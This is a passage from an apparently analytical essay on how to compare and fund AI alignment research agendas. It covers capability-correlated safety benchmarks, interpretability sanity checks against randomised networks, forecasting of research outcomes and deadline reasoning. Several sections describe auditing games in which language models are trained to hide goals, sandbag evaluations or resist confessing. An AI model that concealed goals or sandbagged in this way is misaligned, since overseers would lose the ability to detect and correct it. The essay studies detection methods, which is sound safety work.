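| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

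For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. This comparison slightly favours the argument, because a combined score is less noisy than any single test and so usually correlates better with other tests. A company could therefore have raised its scores on the first five benchmarks by training a larger model and advertised the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks.

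A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models do repeat fewer falsehoods, that is good news, but it isn't evidence for any agenda. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another calibration measure had only 20.1%. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it misleads people who use it to compare different models. It can still work for comparing two techniques on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes. Comparisons between agendas should likewise keep the model fixed. Keeping the model fixed does not help with a benchmark like ETHICS if the worry is about conduct, because a model could know what people consider wrong and do it anyway.

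Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, carried out a similar check on tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, since that is the proportion of unsafe records. Its score is

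F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690,

which beats five of the 21 real models that gave usable answers. All five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent, and the program cannot do so at all.

The agent tests also produced different safety rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models on a test of refusing harmful tasks and last on recognising safe records as safe. The first test scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can also look safe. When Wang and colleagues had only seven models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, so ranking agendas on a handful of models may be unreliable.

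*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same disagreement in a larger set of 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same ability mostly ranked models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety concept did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well built, because a concept such as honesty may have several parts that vary separately. A survey of 40 agent benchmarks, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), concludes that the field covers many risks but that its methods are not yet mature. The worry in 2024 was that many safety scores were all measuring general ability. The newer worry is that safety scores have too little in common for any one of them to represent safety as a whole.

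### There may be nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time showed parts of its brain apparently responding to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

Interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon is an untrained network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so even a convincing explanation of it can't describe anything it learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where methods produced such explanations. In 2018 researchers randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that maps meant to show which parts of a picture had mattered could still look sensible. Others have since obtained plausible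 circuits from random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem with scores for sparse autoencoders applied to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A high interpretability score, such as those that first made people enthusiastic about autoencoders, is therefore weak evidence that the features describe anything the model learned.

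The proposed remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with randomised weights, and count the number *k* of copies on which it does at least as well. The probability of so good a result by chance is then at most about

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1).

If none of 100 copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are just enough to get *p* below the customary threshold of 0.05.

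*Dead Salmons* tests this on BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is favourable. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers were distinguishable from the probes on the randomised copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers, so finding it there shows little about what the model has learned to do.

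Passing the test is still weak evidence for an explanation, since an incompatible explanation can pass it too. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces all the behaviour and concludes that A is the mechanism. A colleague who switches off A concludes the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple and accurate. To find out that the network uses both components, somebody has to set A to 0 while the input is 1 and see that the output does not change. *Dead Salmons* argues that large networks are full of such duplicate pathways, and that researchers should report every explanation that fits their evidence.

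These checks take little effort and apply to practical work as well, because a method can look useful on a task for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Goodfire's 95% accuracy in predicting when neurons fire would be easier to judge if we also had the figure for the same network with random weights. But even *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, since the purpose of that work is to suggest hypotheses, and somebody two weeks into looking at neurons should not have to pass a significance test.

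### The other camp may not accept the test

Ren and colleagues criticize scalable oversight research for using QuALITY and GPQA. Because scores on both benchmarks correlate so closely with general ability, they think many methods developed on them are ways of making models more capable, labelled as oversight. A researcher in scalable oversight could reply that she wants to measure how much more often a judge who could not answer the questions gets them right after hearing a debate, rather than how well a model answers them alone. She needs questions that are hard for the judge, and the correlations do not measure the judge's improvement. Her critics could grant this and still object that companies would develop such methods anyway, because better supervision also makes better products. The two sides disagree about whether wrong answers that nobody can check are a danger or ordinary incompetence,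 and benchmark scores will not resolve that disagreement.

Interpretability is similarly divided between people who want to recover the algorithm a network really uses and people who judge an explanation by its usefulness. *Dead Salmons* favors the second view but offers common ground, since someone who believes in one true algorithm also needs evidence that rules out other candidate algorithms.

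People can read the same result in opposite ways. A critical LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), sees a possible warning sign in some of the behaviour that OpenAI counts as better alignment. That reading is consistent if one fears a system that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. But then neither good nor bad behaviour on such a test would reassure the critic, who should name a test that would.

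### Auditing games

Auditing games, in which people look for a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, avoid some of these problems. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a language model to do what it predicted reward models (separate networks that rate answers during training) would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. They also trained it to conceal this goal, then gave the model to four teams to investigate.

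*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped, because investigators could see which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to the network's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since a model trained to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

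The game showed that people can find a hidden goal without knowing it in advance. It was much weaker as a comparison of methods, because teams differ in skill as well as tools. Even if no team had special tools and each had a 50% chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed 31% of the time. A team also cannot play again once it has learned the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by adding innocent models. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained some models to sandbag, meaning to hide an ability during a test, and gave others harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, to attract suspicion. Without these innocent models, a method that accused every model would have scored perfectly. The investigators could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Probes of internal activity worked better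 than reading transcripts, but the harmless oddities caused false positives. Training a model on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of a Llama model. They used two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess, producing 56 models. The investigator tried each tool 16 times on each model and finished with ten guesses, any one of which could be right.

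With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or change the network's internals raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they did slightly worse than conversation on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. Two tools that used only the model's text reached 15 in 16 on that model.

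This is a fairly direct comparison between looking inside a model and questioning it cleverly, and questioning worked better. But the result may be partly due to the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. The test also requires the model to have the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the untrained Qwen3-14B. Only seven met its standard of showing their behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the untrained model.

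*Pando* (2026) uses a more precisely defined secret. Each model learns a rule for answering yes or no to inputs with ten named fields, such as the details of a car someone might buy. An AI investigator sees ten examples of the model's answers and predicts others. Some investigators also get an interpretability tool's output for the same ten examples, so any improvement must come from the tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses this design with 80 rules and two ways of training, and includes a simple program that predicts from the ten examples without a language model. If an investigator with a tool predicts no better than that program, the tool's explanations have added nothing useful for this task.

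The most troubling follow-up is *The Model Organism Lottery*, in which Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often. Four interpretability tools gave very different results depending on the training method, and no method consistently made habits easiest to find. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a realistic stage of training instead of adding them afterwards, and usually much harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model. Nobody trains the most important faults into models on purpose, so success at finding deliberately trained habits may be weak evidence that the tools will work in practice.

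### What a fair test would need

These experiments suggest how two agendas could be compared fairly when both aim to prevent the same failure. Someone other than the competitors should know the right answer and check beforehand that it is true of the model. About half the models should have nothing wrong with them. The comparison would also need about 70 separate models for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 35% and 58%, and repeated runs on a single model are no substitute.

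Each method should be compared with the simplest alternatives. For an auditing tool, these are ordinary conversation with the model, a second model that writes varied prompts, and a guess made without examining the model. A method that claims to explain learned structure should also be tested on a randomised network. Researchers should put as much effort into the baselines as into the favoured method, since an agenda's supporters have much more reason to improve their own tool than the alternatives.

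Both camps should say before the test what result would change their minds. Taylor and colleagues did something like this. To win outright, their investigators had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every innocent one, and to give evidence that a referee could follow. A test between agendas also needs the losing side to accept the result. Supporters of neuron descriptions might agree to give the method lower priority for auditing if it added nothing to good questioning on realistic models. Their opponents would have to agree to fund more of it if it found faults that questioning had missed. If one side can't name any such result, the test will not settle that dispute, though it may still inform other people.

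The hardest requirement is a reason to think the result will hold for later models. Testing on models that differ in training method, size and family helps, because a tool that works on all of them probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one. A better check is to freeze the tools and scoring, predict which method will do best on models that don't exist yet, record the prediction, and run the comparison once they do. Anthropic's 100 situations gave usable information about Claude Sonnet 4 but much less about its successor, so even a test that has worked needs checking again on each new model.

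## Can anyone tell in advance which research will succeed?

Fair tests on future models take years to arrange, and in the meantime somebody has to decide which agendas to support. Choosing an agenda for its promise makes sense only if people can judge promise better than chance. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge whole alignment agendas, but researchers have studied easier versions of the task, such as reviewing grant applications and predicting the result of a single experiment.

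### Grant reviewers

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score each grant application from 0 (best) to 100, and the agency mostly funds applications in order of score. The first large analysis of the results covered more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Even among applicants with similar records, grants with scores about ten points worse had roughly 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so the scores reflected more than the applicants' reputations.

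Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant that would end up in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

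The two results are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score ten points better went with about 96 more citations on average, which is a lot when half the grants earned fewer than 128. But individual grants varied far more than that. An agency that funds thousands of grants benefits from a small average advantage, but luck could easily outweigh that advantage for someone choosing among a few dozen alignment agendas.

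Both analyses cover only funded grants, because nobody can see what a rejected project would have achieved with the money. This makes reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose scores explain 25% of the variation in results among all applications, and an agency funds the top-scoring fifth. If scores and results both follow bell curves, scores will explain only about 7% of the variation among the funded projects, because the weak applications that reviewers most easily recognised are missing. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers can recognise a hopeless proposal, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can spot serious flaws. The figure is more relevant to a funder who has already discarded the hopeless proposals and wants to rank the rest.

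Reviewers also disagree with one another. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications under realistic conditions. The result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Here too the range was narrow, because the NIH had eventually funded every application, some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. But the narrow range can't fully explain the disagreement, because agreement was also low in a later experiment with 412 scientists and 48 proposals, half of which had failed to get funding.

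Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They looked at whether disagreement was related to factors such as the reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and how thorough the review was, and most of the effects they found were small.

### Screening out and ranking

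People may be better at screening out hopeless agendas than at ranking the good ones. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other rejected it about 82% of the time. Each committee rejected roughly three quarters of all papers, so even if they had decided at random, a paper rejected by one would have been rejected by the other about three quarters of the time.

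Seven years later the organisers checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found no significant relation between reviewers' scores and citations for the 414 accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, for which *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

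That is probably right, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because the accepted papers' scores again covered a narrower range. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if reviewers had judged all papers equally well, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.14 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

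Similar caution applies to a study of grant reviewers. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Yet their scores were further apart for the poorer ones, which is possible because two reviewers can disagree about how bad an application is and still agree not to fund it.

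The evidence suggests that reviewers' scores are useful for coarse distinctions and nearly useless for fine ones. A funder can act on this whether or not reviewers are especially good at spotting failure. By the earlier calculation, a field also loses little by misjudging the relative merits of two agendas it admits. The funder could therefore ask reviewers only whether an agenda has a serious flaw or no plan for making progress, then divide researchers among the agendas that pass according to how crowded each one is. Fang and colleagues suggest something similar for the NIH, with a lottery among the top 20% as one option.

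Reviewers of papers also have an advantage over reviewers of agendas because the research they judge is finished. If they can't tell which of several good papers will be influential, they are unlikely to do better with a ten-year plan. Citations are an imperfect measure of value in both cases, and an especially poor one for alignment, where a widely cited method may do nothing to make advanced AI safer.

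### What happens to exciting ideas when somebody tries them

Most rejected ideas are never tested. To avoid this problem, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* and randomly assigned each an idea about language models to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent about 100 hours each and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. Different experts had scored the ideas beforehand.

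| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human ideas: effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas: effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas: overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas: overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the projects began and slightly lower afterwards, although with 43 projects the final difference could be chance. The early scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting at first tended to be less exciting afterwards.

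The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting success would be. One admitted that the result was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. For six AI ideas, the researchers also replaced expensive human evaluation with automatic scoring, which removed an attractive feature, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

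The study is too small to show that foresight is impossible. Each group had so few ideas that both results are consistent with a true correlation of 0.3, and the scores given after the work were also only opinions. All the ideas were about prompting a model and were meant to take no more than three months. Still, someone who reads an alignment agenda's plan is in much the same position as the first set of reviewers, and can easily mistake the value of success for its likelihood. Asking reviewers to rate the two separately would help, since the formula for expected benefit requires both.

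### Predicting which idea will work

A narrower question is which of two ideas will score higher on given benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers and hid the results. They asked 25 experts to predict the better method in 45 of the pairs, which covered five topics, including alignment. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs.

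Those percentages are 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45, so neither is precise. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly about one time in twelve. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that the descriptions of the ideas contained usable information. Mathematical complexity often misled the experts when the more complicated method was the worse one, and impressive mathematics in an alignment agenda may mislead its evaluators in the same way.

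Wen and colleagues report that models without special training did no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, and a model that guessed independently each time would score only 25% under that rule. Unmodified GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, so it may have some real ability.

Later work reached similar accuracy with a much smaller model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Their trained model was right 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples. It was therefore less like forecasting than the test by Wen and colleagues, in which at least one idea in every pair was newer than GPT-4.1's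 training data.

The most recent models can also estimate how much difference an idea will make. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI systems proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks and then carried them out. Five models saw each change and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. The figure was 94% on one task and 39% on another. All five models underestimated large effects, which makes them less useful for finding breakthroughs.

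The range of ideas in this study probably made the predictors look better than they would in practice. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so that there would be failures as well as successes to predict. Researchers normally choose among ideas that are all meant to help, which are harder to tell apart.

Two other papers show what improves such predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that models ranked new experiments considerably better after seeing records of earlier ones in the same setting. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues had a model choose which of many candidate solutions an AI research agent should run. This raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and the score rose to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. The gain from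 pilots is modest but consistent with the earlier argument that an informative pilot can be worth more than a better guess.

All these successes involve short experiments with an agreed score and many similar past results. An alignment researcher could reasonably use such a model to decide which steering technique to try next. It would be much less useful for predicting whether steering will restrain a superhuman system, because there are no comparable past results. Training on published papers could also bias the model's predictions, since papers rarely describe ideas that failed completely.

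### Neural networks before 2012

People who defend an unpopular agenda often mention neural networks. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often did as well on the small data sets of the time. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet image recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years neural networks dominated the field, and the few people who had persisted with them seemed to have foreseen their success.

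Those supporters of neural networks had reasons for their faith. Since the 1980s they had known a general method, backpropagation, for training networks with several layers. A theorem proved in 1989 showed that even a network with one hidden layer could approximate any continuous function, though it did not show that training would find the right network. By the late 1990s banks were using networks to read handwritten cheques. Supporters attributed their slow progress to networks and data sets that were too small, an explanation anyone could test as computers improved. By 2011 deep networks had cut errors in speech recognition by about a third on a standard test.

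A careful reviewer in 2005 should therefore not have rejected neural networks as hopeless. Researchers had used them to solve one problem in a way that looked as if it would generalise, and had a plan for doing better. But that wasn't enough reason to rank them first. The 2012 victory also depended on graphics chips made for video games and on more than a million labelled pictures, and few people in 2005 could have known that both would arrive in time.

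Supporters of agendas that did not win could make much the same argument. In the 1980s, companies saved money with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Supporters said these programs were limited because they needed more knowledge. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, but people who argue for patience don't cite it.

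Studying only the agendas that succeeded is misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 5 of 100 unpopular agendas will succeed. Of those 5, 4 have early successes and a good explanation for slow progress, but so do 38 of the 95 that will fail. A historian who studies only the winners will find that 80% of them had these features. But only 4 of the 42 agendas with these features will succeed, so a funder who sees them in a new agenda should put its chance of success at just under 10%. That is nearly twice the 5% chance of an average unpopular agenda, so the features are worth looking for, but the agenda will still probably fail.

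Research may be worth pursuing even if it has a low chance of success. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, argues that criteria for choosing research need not pick out the programmes most likely to succeed. They can also prepare science for a future that matters even if it is improbable, such as a crisis in which the accepted theory fails and people need an alternative. This adds to the case for agendas that do not depend on future AI resembling language models. Choosing research this way requires less foresight, but somebody must still judge whether the agenda would help if that future arrived.

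### Making a claim of promise testable

A supporter can turn "this agenda is promising" into something others can check by writing down what she expects, by what date and with what probability. For example, she might give a 60% chance that by December 2027 a probe using a few well-described neurons will match an ordinary probe on the DeepMind team's harmful-intent test. A critic might say 15%. One way to score them is to square the difference between each forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so that lower scores are better. If the probe fails, the supporter scores 0.36 and the critic about 0.02.

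One forecast proves little about a forecaster's skill. It would take nearly 50 yes-or-no predictions to have a good chance of showing that someone who is right 70% of the time does better than chance. No agenda produces 50 decisive results in a decade, so supporters of an agenda should also predict the results of individual experiments, preferably ones where their rivals expect a different result.

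Few forecasts about alignment research can be scored yet. As mentioned earlier, the Alignment Research Center was too optimistic about how soon it would make progress on defining an explanation, and the DeepMind team was too optimistic about how well autoencoder probes would work on unfamiliar prompts. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to ask outsiders for forecasts as well as the people closest to the work.

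In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results, so they cannot later pick whichever analysis looks best. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the requirements for a claim should depend on how people will use it. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. An empirical result offered as a reason to steer a research agenda would need preregistration or an analysis plan, a full report that includes failures, and the materials for others to repeat the work. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would also need an independent attempt to replicate or break it.

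This division suits interpretability. Cammarata could have spent months looking at neurons without preregistering anything, but the stricter standard would apply once he or anyone else used the results to argue that the field should change direction. Current practice seems far from that standard. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is tiny, so the exact proportions mean little.

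Preregistration covers a single study, but an agenda can continue after any number of disappointing studies. Its supporters therefore also need a stopping condition that names a result, a deadline and what they will do if they miss it. The DeepMind team's two-week check does this for a single project. In early 2024, a team working on sparse autoencoders could have written that it would move half its people elsewhere unless autoencoder features beat an ordinary probe on some useful task by the end of the year. It would then have had to run that comparison instead of spending months on reconstruction scores.

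If ARC's agenda is failing, Christiano estimates that ARC might learn this by about the summer of 2027. That estimate is close to a stopping condition, but ARC would also have to say what result would count as failure, such as having no explanation of the small AlgZoo models by then, and how many people would leave the agenda. Someone outside ARC should judge whether the condition has been met, because supporters can nearly always find a reason to wait. Meeting the condition need not end the agenda. Two or three people could continue it while the rest work on something else, much as neural network research survived its unpopular years with few supporters.

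## How deadlines and automated research change the choice

A few supporters could keep working on neural networks through their unpopular years because they had no deadline. Alignment researchers may have one, because a method for controlling dangerous systems has to be ready by the time people need it. An agenda that needs six years is more likely to be late than one that needs a single year.

A deadline can reverse the ranking in the earlier invented example, where agenda A, the modest improvement, was worth 0.12 units per researcher-year and agenda B, the long shot, was worth 0.15. Suppose A takes one year and B takes six, and each year brings a 20% chance that any later result comes too late to matter. A's result has an 80% chance of arriving in time, which reduces its value to 0.096. B's chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which reduces its value to about 0.04. B is now worth less than half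 as much as A, although its estimated chance of working hasn't changed. The informative pilot had raised B's value to 0.35, but the same delay reduces that to about 0.09, still slightly below A.

### When the deadline might be

The 20% annual risk is a made-up figure, and the plans of people in the field imply very different ones. A 50% chance of dangerous systems within three years works out to a risk of about 20% a year, while the same chance within ten years works out to about 7%. Nanda's team thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive in two to five years but accepts work that produces results within ten, while Anthropic's interpretability team has chosen a horizon of 6 to 18 months. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives no date for broadly superhuman AI but suspects it will differ less from today's systems than today's systems differ from those of 2016.

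The date also depends on the ability being forecast. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI may surpass people at mathematics well before it can do most other work. If so, a mathematical agenda could get a great deal of help from AI before the systems it is meant to control exist.

Disagreement about the deadline is a reason to support some slow work. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is still 20%, so A's value stays at 0.096. But B's chance of arriving in time rises to the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, or about 41%, because a 5% risk raises that chance more than a 35% risk lowers it.

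| Expected benefit per researcher-year (invented figures) | No deadline | 20% risk each year | Either 5% or 35% each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda A, one year | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Agenda B, six years | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Agenda B, six years, with an informative pilot | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With the pilot, B is ahead of A again. It would be worth more than twice as much as A if the risk is 5%, but only a third as much if the risk is 35%. A field that puts everyone on quick work will do well if the deadline is close, but will waste the extra time if it isn't. This argument doesn't favor every slow agenda, since without the pilot B is behind A at either risk level.

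Christiano gives another reason to work on slow agendas. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People would then try to delay uncontrollable AI, and he expects them to gain months or years, not decades. He thinks even a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, despite dramatic evidence of danger. Those years would be chaotic, with most people focused on immediate threats. If an agenda like B needed six years of work and had already had four, people would need to gain only two more. So a slow agenda can be worth starting even if it will probably be unfinished when existing methods break down.

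Christiano doesn't expect much from any single agenda of this kind. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks very few other options offer as much. One could object that later AI systems will do this research faster, so people should concentrate on keeping control until then. Christiano replies that AI systems' conceptual work may still be "slop" optimised to look good in the short term, just when people most need that work. Whether he is right depends on what AI systems can do as researchers, which has changed a great deal in 2026.

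### What AI-written proofs speed up

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that two similar-looking calculations differ greatly in difficulty. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but Valiant thought the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the table's size. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it within four hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

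The previous month, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had already acknowledged in September that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Tao (2026) published their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

This makes an agenda cheaper to pursue if its researchers can state their problems precisely. Winer describes ARC's search for estimators as extremely parallelisable, because each kind of network is a separate problem that ARC could give to a different group of academics. ARC could presumably give many of these problems to AI systems too, and it is hiring someone to lead the automation of its technical work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the safety start-up Resolution had AI agents translate a large piece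 of existing geometry into Lean, as groundwork for a theory of how networks generalise. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, and other agents then carried it out in about a week, writing about 600,000 lines for an estimated $135,000. The company has since used the translation to extend parts of the theory.

If automation cut agenda B from six years to two and left A unchanged, B's value under the 20% yearly risk would rise from about 0.04 to 0.15 × 0.8², or 0.096, equal to A's. But if automation also cut A from a year to four months, A's value would rise to about 0.11 and again exceed B's. Automation therefore strengthens the case for a slow agenda only if it saves that agenda more time than it saves the alternatives. Theory may gain more than research that must wait for long training runs, but experimental work is getting faster too.

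Proofs are also only part of theoretical work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that one of his best theorems is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, points out that Lean checks each step of a proof but not whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Experts agree on the right statement for a conjecture as old as Valiant's, but in alignment, finding the right statement is often the open problem.

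ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is a good example because it requires an estimator to be "mechanistic" without defining the term. An AI system asked to satisfy only the other two conditions could return an estimator that still relies on sampling, but less obviously. Winer lists several such estimators that ARC would reject, including one that builds a ridiculously complicated object from the network and then trusts its average on 100 samples. This list helps a person who understands its purpose, but a system that searches for any construction the rules permit may find one that isn't on the list.

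*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* predicts that mathematical alignment theory may speed up greatly but still face philosophical hurdles. A commenter on *mathematicians are feeling the doom* goes further and sees alignment as more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one. If that is right, AI-written proofs will help least with agent foundations.

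Understanding the proofs also takes time. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. A mathematician can accept such a theorem once Lean has checked the proof and study it later, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a theorem applies to a real model has to understand at least its assumptions.

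### Research that nobody can mark

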